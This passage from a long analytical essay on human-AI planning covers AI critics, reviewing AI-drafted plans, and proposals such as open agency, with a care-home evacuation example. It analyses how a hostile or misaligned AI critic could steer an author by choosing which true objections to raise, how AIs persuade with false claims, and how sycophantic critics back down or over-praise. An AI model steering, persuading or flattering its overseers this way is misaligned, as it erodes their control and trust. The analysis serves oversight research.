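| Chen and colleagues | Whether students had an AI partner | Not measured |

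The order seems to affect the kind of mistakes people make more than the number. When pilots drafted first, they gave storms more room but overlooked the wind. When they received a route first, they saved fuel, but some trusted a forecast they had good reason to doubt. An organisation choosing between the two orders therefore needs to know which mistake is worse, and the answer will differ between a delivery company and an airline.

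The evidence for drafting first is weaker when the AI is better on ordinary cases. Doctors working with an AI that outscored them by 12 points gained nothing measurable from going first and may have made worse decisions about what to do next. The experiment that favours drafting first used a case chosen because the computer would fail. Such cases still matter, but if they are rare, human drafting will probably help only occasionally.

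None of the five studies tested the arrangement that matters most for advanced planners. To test it, researchers would need an AI that beats people on most problems but occasionally makes a dangerous mistake, and people who know the field well. One group would draft plans and receive an independent critique, and another would review the AI's plans with enough time to do it properly. If dangerous mistakes were rare, the researchers would have to plant some, as Ghosh and colleagues did, or run a very large trial. They would also have to give both groups the same total time. Otherwise, if the group that drafted first did better, the extra time it spent on the problem might be the reason.

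## Is the human still the author when the critic is more capable?

An author can write every word of a plan and still have little control over its content when the critic knows more than she does. The critic can steer her without lying or suggesting anything, by objecting until she arrives at a plan it accepts. At the level of risk assumed earlier, the limit on how much harm a hostile critic can do this way disappears after 14 yes-or-no verdicts. In experiments, people catch some of a capable AI's false claims but miss many others. Rules about what a critic may say can reduce its control, but they usually make it less helpful too.

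### Four rounds on one plan

The manager of a care home beside a rising river has to move 60 residents. In her draft plan, they leave on Saturday morning, travel by bus and stay in a school across the river, where the home's own staff look after them. She gives the draft to an AI critic that knows more than she does about floods and transport.

| Round | The critic's objection | Her revision |
|---|---|---|
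| 1 | The river may flood the road before Saturday | Leave on Friday night |
| 2 | Some residents cannot sit up on a bus | Use ambulances |
| 3 | The ambulances cannot make enough trips across the river in one night | Go to the hospital on the near side |
| 4 | The home has too few night staff to cover a hospital ward | Hospital nurses take over |

In the fifth round the critic has no objection, so she stops. Nothing remains of her draft except the aim of getting everyone out.

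Every objection was true, every revision was sensible, and she could have refused any of them. But the critic influenced which plan she wrote by choosing what to mention. It could have told her instead that frail people often fall when staff move them at night, and that the town would have no ambulances left for anyone else. She might then have decided to move them in adapted buses on Friday afternoon.

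The critic's steering may save lives if the road does flood on Saturday, but it is dangerous when the critic is wrong or has other aims. A physician using ATTENDING in the 1980s could dismiss a poor objection because she generally knew more than the program did, but the manager often lacks the knowledge to do so.

### Counting the critic's influence

A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, which can halve the number of plans still under consideration. Twenty verdicts can therefore single out one plan among 1,048,576, provided the critic can predict how the author will respond to each. Written criticism carries far more information. A 500-word page would carry 500 bits even if each word were a choice between only two possibilities, and a real page has room to spell out the whole evacuation plan.

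The earlier N × p limit on the chance of choosing a harmful plan from N human drafts assumed that the chooser took no part in the writing. We can extend it to critics, although this extension is our own derivation and not a published result. Suppose a critic sends k bits in total. There are 2^k possible sequences of verdicts, and the author would end up with some plan after each one. Assume that no single sequence itself raises the risk, so that if she received that sequence regardless of what she wrote, her final plan would carry a hidden serious harm with a probability of at most p. Even a hostile critic that can predict her perfectly then succeeds only if at least one of those 2^k plans is harmful:

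Chance of a harmful final plan ≤ 2^k × p

| Bits from the critic | Possible sequences | Limit if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 81.9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | None |

Statisticians use the same counting step when analysts query one data set repeatedly and base each question on the previous answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses the length of an output's description to limit how much the output can reveal about the data. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives a simpler version, where the leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

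The limit describes the worst case, and an honest critic will usually lower the risk. But it is easy to overlook how many bits a critic's feedback contains. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of AI agents in which the critic gives each draft a score from 0 to 100. Two rounds of scores allow 10,201 combinations, which is enough to use up the guarantee.

The assumption about single messages can also fail easily. Bare verdicts come close to meeting it, although an author who hears "no" a dozen times may run out of ordinary ideas and try strange ones. A single sentence of written criticism can violate it. If a critic tells an engineer that the backup pump is unnecessary, that may raise the chance of a harmful plan, whatever she had drafted. The formula offers no protection against written criticism from a hostile source.

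### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. But if she hasn't found out what the options are worth, she does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse, so real authority goes to whoever has the information.

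Suppose the manager can judge 30 per cent of the critic's points for herself, and the critic knows the right answer to 95 per cent of them. The critic then has real authority over about 67 per cent of the points (0.7 × 0.95). If she could judge 80 per cent, its share would fall to 19 per cent.

A human who defers to the critic is not necessarily being lazy. If they would want the same thing nine times in ten, she gets what she wants on about 90 per cent of points by deferring whenever she cannot judge. In the model, she would get it on only 30 per cent if she never deferred. She therefore has good reason to give up control, and more reason when she is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole show that both conditions increase a subordinate's real authority.

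The model also gives a reason for humans to keep drafting. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to approve it. An author has at least started her own investigation before the critic's report arrives. How much authority she keeps depends on how many of the critic's objections that work prepares her to judge.

### Can people check a stronger critic?

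AI critics find real faults. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who read AI critiques of summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws than they found unaided. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60 per cent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent of those from each paper's best human reviewer.

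However, between 14 and 18 per cent of the criticisms from the three AI models were wrong or unclear, compared with 8 per cent for the best human reviewers. If such errors are independent, a list of five objections from GPT-5.2 contains at least one bad one about half the time. Some of these apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes, since two experts judging the same criticism agreed on its correctness only 86 per cent of the time. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents, or exaggerating minor issues. An author who knows her field has a good chance of spotting the first kind. She may have more trouble with the rare cases in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) in which AI reviewers confidently criticised details of figures they had not seen.

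The way an AI presents its view affects how well people can check it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI's help. When the AI showed a wrong verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than they did alone. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more encouraging. People answered a set of mathematics questions less accurately than a small AI model, which was right 46 per cent of the time. But they reached 53 per cent accuracy when they critiqued the model's answers, and 56 per cent when they went on to critique critiques. The model was far weaker than today's best, so the result may not hold for a critic that makes subtler mistakes.

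*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people heard arguments from a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after hearing the AI's case. When a single AI was assigned to argue for one of the statements, whether true or false, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent. When two AIs argued against each other, it rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Guessing would score 50, so even after a debate these non-experts were not much better than chance. A lone AI critic of a human's draft is closer to the single adviser than to the debate.

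An AI can also persuade people with false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with champion debaters and professional canvassers to change the views of members of the public. The AI was not trying to persuade the experts, so the study does not show that experts are persuaded by AI. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

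The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, but that decline would not help an author who acts on her plan the next day. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, so an expert author may be harder to steer.

Authors also ignore critics, as the clinical officers in Kenya often did. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomised study at a machine learning conference, found that only 26.6 per cent of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews changed them. But acceptance may grow with trust. OpenAI has an AI review all of its internal code changes, and Trębacz reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that developers react positively 80 per cent of the time, but that over-reliance is a new risk. None of these studies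 followed an author through many rounds of feedback from a critic that was trying to steer her.

### Critics that give way

A critic can also fail in the opposite way, by deferring to the author. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes 2024 research in which many chatbots gave more positive feedback on things the user was invested in and often backed down from correct answers when challenged. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) reports that chatbots endorse users' views significantly more often than other people do. The scale for excessive praise in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) lists praising work to avoid necessary criticism as one fault.

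Such a critic would call the Saturday evacuation plan thorough. If it mentioned the flood, it would drop the point as soon as the manager replied that the road had never flooded. She would then be the sole author of a plan that strands 60 people. She might have been better off with no critic, because a report that finds no problems makes her more confident in the plan.

A critic can defer to the human author and still steer her plan. If it gives way whenever she pushes back, she will win the arguments on subjects she knows, but it will still control the rest of the plan.

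When a critic raises no objections, the plan may be good or the critic may be deferential, so an organisation has to test its critic on drafts with known faults. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) does this with 100 errors planted in ten papers. That test counts the errors a critic finds but not its false objections, so a critic that objected to everything would score well. Testers therefore need some sound drafts too, and they should argue with the critic to see which objections it keeps.

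### Letting the critic say less

One remedy is to have the critic report faults without proposing repairs. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* may write at most 1,000 words and may not rewrite the document or offer detailed revisions. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) takes a similar rule from university writing centres, where feedback should encourage reflection instead of prescribing exact fixes.

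If the human makes the revisions, the critic can't dictate the text. This matters because people and AIs revise differently. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and AI models revised the same 86 essays after the same expert comments. The students made small changes in varied directions, while the AI models made larger changes that pushed the essays in the same direction. The models sometimes altered a writer's conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar. In a separate experiment, people who used an AI mainly for advice or information wrote essays much like those of people without one, though they had chosen to use it that way rather than being assigned to.

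But the rule leaves the critic free to choose which faults to report. The care-home critic never proposed a repair and still replaced the whole draft. The rule can also lower quality. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics that could identify errors but gave little specific guidance improved AI models' answers only marginally. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), an AI model corrected its wrong answer after the critic added a suggested fix. A person may need less help than these models if she knows her field, or more if she is a novice.

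Capping the number of rounds and the length of each message reduces steering more directly, because each bit removed halves the limit on harm. If a critic may tick up to three faults on a list of 20, it has 1,351 possible replies. The limit on harm is then 13.5 per cent after one round, and after two there is no limit. Shorter messages also persuade less. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect on opinion fell by roughly 30 per cent.

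When the number of rounds is capped, nobody checks the last revision. If the manager had stopped after two rounds, her plan would have left the ambulances unable to make enough trips, a problem she introduced when she fixed the previous one.

### Adding more critics

A second critic can mention what the first leaves out, such as the danger of moving frail people at night. But this removes steering only if the critics differ. Kim and colleagues tested AI models from three companies, and pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers still matched 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for human reviewers. A human would probably be a more independent second critic than another AI.

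More critics should improve the plan, but they take up the author's time. Three AI critics with five objections each would give her 15 to judge, and two or three would be wrong. She could include among the critics an older, well-tested AI that is easier to follow. In one test in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7 to 75 per cent. A weaker critic will still miss some faults that the best would find.

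Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that a reviewer who criticises a paper should not alone turn that criticism into a recommendation to accept or reject the paper. Someone else should first check whether the evidence supports the criticism. If plans were reviewed this way, the critic who raises objections would not also decide when the plan is ready, so the manager could no longer treat the critic's silence as a sign that it is. The review would need another reader and take somewhat longer.

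### Objections a person can check

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when someone can accept an AI's claim based on an argument she could not have produced herself. She asks for details one at a time and checks each one. Only passed checks count as evidence, however convincing the explanation sounds. If a false claim has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing each check, whatever the AI answers, it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten.

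True claims can also fail. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98 per cent of rounds, a true claim passes all ten rounds only 82 per cent of the time. The guarantee also depends on knowing how often a check would let a false claim through, which has to be established for each application. Zhang and colleagues simulated the method with AI models in both roles but did not test it on people.

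The manager can check some objections this way. She can count the ambulances, time one trip and work out how many residents they could move by morning. Limiting the critic to objections she can check would prevent much of the steering that relies on false claims or eloquence, but the critic could still select true objections that all push in one direction. She would also lose objections that rest on judgement, such as a warning that residents will panic if staff wake them at night. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in peer review, where a reviewer can check whether a paper reports its methods completely, but nobody can reliably establish its importance when the decision is due.

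### Why better criticism weakens the limit

The counting argument that limits the harm a hostile critic can do also limits how much a helpful one can improve the plan. With 5 bits, a perfect critic can at most lead the author to the best of 32 plans. On the earlier bell-curve assumptions, that plan would be about 2.1 standard deviations better than her average, and the limit on harm would be 0.32 per cent. With 10 bits, the gain rises to about 3.2 standard deviations and the limit on harm to 10.2 per cent, because a message that can pick out an excellent plan can also pick out a terrible one.

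Both calculations assume that no message changes the odds by itself, but a critic that knows more than the author is useful mainly because its messages do. A warning that the road will flood before Saturday improves almost any evacuation plan if it is true, but may make almost any plan worse if it is false. If the manager allows only bare verdicts, she keeps the guarantee for a few rounds but loses most of what the critic knows. If she lets it explain, she gets that knowledge but has to rely on her own ability to check it, as she would if she were reviewing an AI's plan. Her draft still helps, because writing it taught her about the problem. But she has thought through less of the plan herself the more the critic improves it, and by the fourth round she is approving a hospital transfer she never set out to plan.

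## What can people do instead of drafting the plan?

The care-home manager could have let the AI write the evacuation plan. She might then review the plan, run mechanical tests on it, or choose among several AI plans. She might also write only the goal and constraints, or sketch her own plan before looking at the AI's.

Reviewing is usually the quickest of these, but it keeps little of the protection that comes from writing the plan. In software, people approved more work without comment once AI increased the volume. Mechanical tests worked well for two drives on Mars, but few other fields have such a good simulator. Sketching a plan first takes a few extra minutes and preserves more of an author's knowledge, though little direct evidence supports this.

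### Why checking is often easier than writing

Checking a plan is easier than writing one because the checker doesn't have to search for a plan that works. The manager might spend an hour finding a timetable that gets 60 residents out with four ambulances before the road floods, but she can add up the trips in a finished timetable in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check could also produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, though this search takes more work than a single check.

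AI models show the same pattern in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended problems and then marked each step of their own solutions as correct or incorrect. Their marks matched those of human annotators more often than their steps were correct. A model that marked every step as correct would have scored the same on both measures, so these models must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

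Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one, especially when a problem has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. Anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to tell whether two large networks with the same number of links differ. Similarly, almost anyone can write a plan to improve how a school teaches reading, but few people could tell whether a given plan will work.

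Delay is part of the reason. The manager will know by Saturday whether the road has flooded, but the school may wait years for results, and by then its pupils and teachers will have changed too. Plans also rest on unstated assumptions, such as the hospital having 60 free beds. To notice a missing step, a reviewer has to think of it herself, which is much the same work as writing the plan. Most of the severe errors reported in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, so reviewers may save the least time on the faults that matter most. Where there is no exact test, reviewers have to choose plans by judgement, which improves the average plan but doesn't guarantee that any one plan is good.

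### Setting the acceptance rule in advance

If the AI's aims differ from the reviewer's, it can offer her the plan that best serves its own aims among those she prefers to having no plan. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) analyzes how much of the resulting loss she can recover by announcing a minimum standard before the search begins.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, an agent draws a known number of candidate plans at random and proposes one to the person it works for, who never sees the others. If she rejects every plan below a threshold, the agent does best by proposing its favourite among those that pass. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, however far the agent's interests are from hers, some threshold always gives her at least half the value she could expect if she saw every candidate and chose for herself. If a plan's value to her is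 unrelated to its value to the agent, she can get at least 63 per cent.

In the proof, the threshold is a value that the best candidate has an even chance of beating. Half the time, at least one plan passes and the person gets at least the threshold. Whenever a plan passes, there is at least an even chance that no other plan does, in which case the agent has to propose that one. So on average she also gets at least half of each plan's excess value above the threshold. Since the best candidate is worth at most the threshold plus the sum of these excesses, she gets on average at least half of what it is worth.

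Suppose the AI draws ten plans, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the manager. The best of the ten will be worth about 91 on average. An AI with exactly opposite aims and no rule to satisfy would offer her the worst, worth about 9 on average. If she accepts only plans worth at least 80, at least one will qualify about 89 per cent of the time, so she will get at least 71 on average. The general guarantee is lower because it also covers much less favourable cases.

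The result depends on strong assumptions. She has to know roughly how good the plans for such a problem tend to be, or she cannot set a sensible threshold. She must also judge each plan's value to her correctly, and no plan can leave her worse off than doing nothing. A hidden harm breaks the last two assumptions, because she might rate a plan at 85 when it will drown someone. Finally, she has to keep to the rule. In the example, there is an 11 per cent chance that no plan meets the threshold, and a manager facing a rising river will be tempted to accept a plan she rates at 70. If the AI can predict that, the threshold no longer protects her.

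Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a similar guarantee for cases where everyone knows the options but not which are feasible. For example, the manager may know every possible shelter but not which have room. The reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) describes later work in which the agent proposes a set of actions that must fit together, which is closer to a real plan.

### Do reviewers improve on the AI's work?

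In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. They outperformed people by 0.46 when people were the better partner, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

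Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better than either alone at another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a person would with a plan drafted by AI.

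Most of these tasks involved choosing from a fixed list, which differs from judging a plan. In tasks where people created something open-ended, the combination did 0.19 better than the better partner working alone, though this could be due to chance. The age of the studies may also matter, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

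However, newer research finds the same loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text and plans. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the studies tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact numbers may change, but the direction matches the earlier result.

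People might do better if they learned how their decisions turned out. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did about 0.3 better, although that estimate is uncertain and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally. If Berger and colleagues are right, reviewers of long-term plans are in a poor position, because they may wait years to learn which plans they should have rejected.

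On this evidence, a reviewer who plans less well than the AI will probably make its plans slightly worse on average when she overrules it. Her review could still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare disaster, a benefit these experiments could not measure.

### When AI writes faster than people can review

In the earlier example, AI drafting saves time only if review takes well under 25 minutes, the break-even point, so organisations have a reason to keep reviews short. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

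By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many. Damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems. They studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

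Other research also finds reduced scrutiny, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few heavy users of AI may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in the open-source projects it studied received no explicit review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-written code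 than human-written code. He et al. found no such difference.

Organisations can also use AI for review, but this may not solve the problem of handling more code changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no evidence that it does, and its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they are already struggling with the volume.

Someone who only reviews the plan therefore keeps one of the protections of drafting it, clear responsibility, and only if she has time to read it. If she knows enough to amend the plan, she isn't limited to accepting or rejecting it. But she doesn't know the rejected options as an author would, and the AI may have searched thousands of drafts for the one she is most likely to approve. Programmers also have an advantage over most planners, because they can run the code to see whether it works.

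### Two drives on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had a similar advantage when they tried using AI to draft plans for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human drivers normally study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover receives new instructions. For these two drives, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the waypoints.

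According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own work.

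The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its projected positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers split that part of the route into shorter segments. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

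NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners. That is true of the draft, but people made an edit before the plan was final. The edit mattered because sand can end a mission. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. But the published accounts come from the two organisations that ran the project, and two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent.

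### Why good simulators are rare

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a reliable mechanical check must track the truth, require far fewer resources than producing a candidate, and hold up against a system trained to fool it. The paper finds such checks only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. A simulated rover comes closer to that standard than most checks, though it does not fully meet it. JPL built the real rover and has been planning drives on Mars for 28 years, and the rocks do not react to its plans. The care-home manager has no simulation of 60 frail residents, the ambulance crews, and the other people in town who may need an ambulance that night.

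She can still test parts of her plan. A short program could check that the ambulances have time for every trip, and another could compare each resident's medicines with the hospital's stock. In DASH-2, a simple rule about infrared sensors and cloud might have caught the faulty plan the general gave as an example. If tests like these cut the review from five minutes to two, AI drafting in the earlier example would produce about 19 usable plans an hour instead of 9.7, not counting the time to build the tests.

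She may trust a pass too much. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates what someone claims, what the computer runs and the result it reports. A valid result applies only to what the computer ran. If the program assumes that an ambulance carries two residents when it carries one, it will correctly report that the trips fit the timetable, but nobody will be able to follow that timetable. The paper cites a project that translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a form that computers can check. Other AIs did most of the work of checking whether the translations kept their meaning, and many of the translated statements turned out to be wrong.

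An AI that keeps revising a plan until it passes also selects for whatever gets past the test, as the search did in the robot-arm experiment. Larger plans are also harder to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that people must operate their checking tools correctly and interpret the output, which eventually becomes too much for them as the work grows longer.

Mechanical checks reduce review time and catch faults that their builders expected, but they do not show the reviewer why the AI chose its plan. They can also make it unclear who is responsible if everyone assumes that someone else decided what to test.

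### Choosing among several AI plans

A reviewer who receives several plans can see some of the alternatives she would miss with only one. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a perfect judge who picks the best of five independent plans gains about 1.2 standard deviations over taking one at random. If her judgement correlates at 0.5 with true quality, she gains half as much. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* confirms this rule in simulations. Reviewing all five plans for five minutes each would take 25 minutes, about as long as she would need to write and revise a plan herself. She would do better to spend a minute on each of three plans and then five minutes on her favourite.

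The plans need to differ in ways that matter. An AI asked for three options may return the same plan with three departure times. The manager could instead ask for the best plan that crosses the river, the best that stays on the near side, and the best that keeps everyone at home on the upper floor. A physician with a ventilated patient could ask for one plan that prioritizes blood oxygen and another that prioritizes controlling pressure in the skull. She would then see a choice between goals that the AI would have made for her if it had returned only one plan.

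Choosing from several plans does less to protect her from an AI with different aims. If the AI can predict which plan she will pick from any list, it can assemble a list that leads her to the one that serves its aims, for example by listing that plan with two bad ones. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, in their model, a single proposal with the right acceptance rule does at least as well as any more elaborate procedure. Their proof assumes that she already knows what every plan is worth to her, so it leaves out the main benefit of options for someone still working out her goals.

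Using separate AIs can help if they want plans on opposite sides of the decider's favourite. In the earlier example, doing nothing was at 0, her favourite plan was at 4, and an AI that wanted 10 could get her to accept 8. If a second AI wants −5, it can offer her 1 and win, since 1 is closer to 4. The first must then offer less than 7 to win her back, and further rounds push both offers towards 4. But if both AIs want 10, neither has any reason to offer her a plan closer to 4. AIs trained on similar material may well want similar plans.

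The plans may also share mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. The manager and all three evacuation plans might rely on the same outdated flood map. Having options gives her some of the knowledge she would have gained by drafting the plan, and a better chance of rejecting a bad one, but it does not reduce the selection pressure behind the plans she sees.

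### Writing the goal and leaving the plan to the AI

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes a way of working with AI in which people give an end goal and constraints, and the system finds the means. Taxi passengers do much the same when they name a destination and let the driver choose the route. This lets people use plans they could not have written, since specifying every step in advance may be difficult or impossible, particularly when they are uncertain.

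In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends something similar for programmers. He argues that people who inspect every line of AI code become a bottleneck, and that they should write specifications, quality checks and guidance instead. When the result is poor, they should correct these instructions rather than repair the code by hand, so that the next result is better. This works best for tasks that recur, but the manager will probably evacuate the home only once.

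The US Army is testing this division of labour with COA-GPT, which generates military courses of action and was part of a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, leaders convey what they want partly by drawing on a shared map, and the system generates and compares options. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team is a major scientific hurdle. The Army hopes to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but the announcement includes no measurements of speed or quality.

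In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes a broader division of labor for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Planning models take goals as prompts and produce plans. Diverse, independent systems help people compare and evaluate the plans, and separate agents carry out small steps while others monitor the results. Drexler argues for combining human guidance with AI planning in this way instead of relying on a single opaque agent.

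The researcher davidad borrowed the name "open agency" and added formal verification. He now calls his draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, largely outdated and points to Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA. In the original proposal, as summarised in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, people and machines first build a model of the world, and people state which futures they want. An AI then uses that model to plan, and acting in real time is a separate job. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* explains that agents trained for single tasks, with time limits on their goals, would carry out the parts of the plan.

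| | Who sets the goal | Who proposes the plan | Who judges it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | Military leaders | The AI, with several options | Soldiers, using the AI's comparisons | Soldiers and their systems |
| Drexler's proposal | People | AI planning models | People, aided by independent evaluation systems | Task-specific agents |
| davidad's proposal | People, who state which futures they want | An AI, using the model of the world | Formal checks and safety tests | Agents trained for single tasks |

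In all three, people write the goal but not the first draft of the plan. Research on human-AI teams gives some support for dividing work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2026 analysis that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The main risk in writing a specification is leaving something out. An AI told to cut a city's energy costs might shut off a hospital's power if nobody had ruled that out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) explains why such gaps are easy to miss. Applying a specification means judging something that already exists, but writing one means producing a list from scratch, and nothing on the list shows what is missing. The paper examines specifications that AI models write, so asking an AI to list the constraints does not remove the problem.

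davidad's proposal faces a larger version of the same difficulty. A reader of *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* asked how complete the model of the world has to be. Even to guarantee that a screen shows which program is running, would it need to include every undiscovered security flaw that could tamper with the screen? Another objection concerns Drexler's claim that systems with many parts are easier to redirect. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts and can be very hard to change.

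People can correct some omissions by reviewing the plan while the AI is still writing it. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, work out when to review if only a few reviews are possible. They assume that each review brings the AI back in line with what the person wants, and that the AI then drifts further with every step it takes alone. Later reviews also take more work, because there is more to read. The best schedule starts with short gaps between reviews and gradually lengthens them. For example, a person might review a 14-step plan after steps 2, 5 and 9. Luo and Ding report that experiments with literature reviews and web pages supported this. But the schedule leaves the last five steps unread, so a dangerous plan would still need a final check.

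Setting out goals and constraints took ten minutes in the earlier example, and a five-minute review brings the human time to 15 minutes. The person still decides what the plan is for and can rule out some unwanted offers in advance, as with Kleinberg and Kleinberg's threshold. She remains clearly responsible for what she asked for, but learns little about the choices the AI made within her constraints.

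### Sketching a plan before seeing the AI's

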